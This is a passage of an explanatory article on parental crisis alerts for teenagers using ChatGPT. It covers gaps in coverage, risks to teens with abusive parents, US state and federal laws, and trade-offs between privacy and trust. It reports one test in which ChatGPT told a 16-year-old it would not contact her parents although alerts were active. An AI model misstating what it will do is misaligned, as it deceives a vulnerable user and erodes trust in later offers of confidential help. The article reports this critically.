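An alert depends on the teenager using the linked account. If she chats without logging in, opens a second account or uses another company's chatbot, OpenAI has no parent to contact. The same is true if she registers as an adult and OpenAI fails to notice. OpenAI did not notice with any of the test accounts that Common Sense Media registered as adults, even after about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework.

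These gaps add up quickly. If 30% of teenagers had linked accounts, 80% of their crisis conversations took place on those accounts, and OpenAI caught 70% of them, parents would hear about

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or about 17% of crises. Perfect detection would raise this only to 24%, while doubling the share of linked families would raise it to 34%. The real percentages are unknown, but Torney and Radesky point out that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people do not understand them or do not use them. If chatbots are similar, getting families to link accounts may matter more than improving detection.

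Alerts could also put some teenagers in danger. One of the girls in Common Sense Media's test, 14-year-old Amara, lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. OpenAI's help page describes no way for a teenager to choose a different adult to receive the alert, or for reviewers to withhold it if the parent seems to be the problem.

Amara could refuse her father's invitation to link accounts, but that may not be safe either. If she accepted and later unlinked them, he would get a notification. Trusted Contact would let her choose an aunt or a teacher instead, but only once she turned 18. OpenAI could fix this by letting teenagers name a second adult. It would need to check who that adult was, since a stranger who had befriended a 13-year-old online might want to be her contact.

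### What the law requires

Utah's HB 452, which took effect in May 2025, was one of the first American laws on mental health chatbots. It applies to chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would think do so, which probably excludes ordinary use of ChatGPT. Companies must make clear that the chatbot is not human, and with some exceptions they may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or what users type. The law does not require companies to tell parents anything.

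California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring the user to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. These notices go to the user, not to a parent. From July 2027, companies must report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they have made, but these figures will not cover parental alerts.

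Common Sense Media says a newer California law will require companies to turn off settings such as personalised advertising for teenagers in the state. Teenagers should not be able to turn these back on themselves, even if they unlink from a parent. As introduced in September 2025, a federal bill called the CHAT Act would have required companies to tell parents immediately about any conversation with a companion chatbot that involved suicidal thoughts. Reviewers would have had no chance to rule out false alarms or consider whether telling the parent was safe.

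### Safety, privacy and trust

The main argument for alerts is that a parent can do things a chatbot cannot, such as sit with a daughter, lock away medicines and drive her to hospital. The best alerts might also inform parents who have asked calmly and learned nothing. The school apps Alongside and Sonar phone guardians quickly, which shows that a fast response is possible, at least for a much smaller service than ChatGPT.

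In 2025, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called OpenAI's parental controls "a good starting point" and said they worked best alongside conversations and family rules. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Torney said parents would take OpenAI's announcements to mean that the chatbot "will tell you if your kid is in trouble". A parent who believes this may stop asking how their child is doing and take the absence of an alert as a sign that the child is fine, and so know less than if the alerts did not exist.

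Privacy is the main argument against automatic alerts. OpenAI doesn't show parents the conversation, but its own reviewers have to read what the teenager wrote. Some teenagers might mind this less than their parents reading it, and others might mind it more. Companies can also lose control of the conversations they keep, or sell them. *AI Weekly*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, reports that the chat logs of 20 million Character.AI users are part of the company's bankruptcy sale. Those logs would exist even without parental alerts, so this is more a reason to delete conversations sooner than to leave parents uninformed in an emergency.

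The idea that alerts make teenagers confide less is still conjecture. The older experiments with virtual interviewers and doctors' promises of confidentiality give some reason to expect it, because people seemed more willing to open up when they expected privacy. A teenager who knows that certain words will alert her parents may avoid those words or use a different chatbot. The teenagers with the most to hide would then be the first to leave, and the alerts would mostly cover those who already talk to their parents.

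For this to happen, teenagers would have to know about the alerts, and ChatGPT may mislead them. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, it told a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although her account was linked and the alerts were on. That might keep her talking, but if her mother then received an alert, she would have good reason to distrust the next adult or helpline that promised to be discreet. Parents can prevent some of this distrust by explaining, when they link the accounts, that they will not see their child's chats but may get a message if the child's life seems to be in danger.

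Alerts could also have the opposite effect, because some teenagers want a parent to know but cannot bring themselves to say it, and might be relieved not to have to. OpenAI could look for either effect by checking whether teenagers mention distress less often after linking their accounts to a parent's. But a fall would be hard to interpret, because the teenagers might have felt better, started talking to their parents, or moved to another chatbot.
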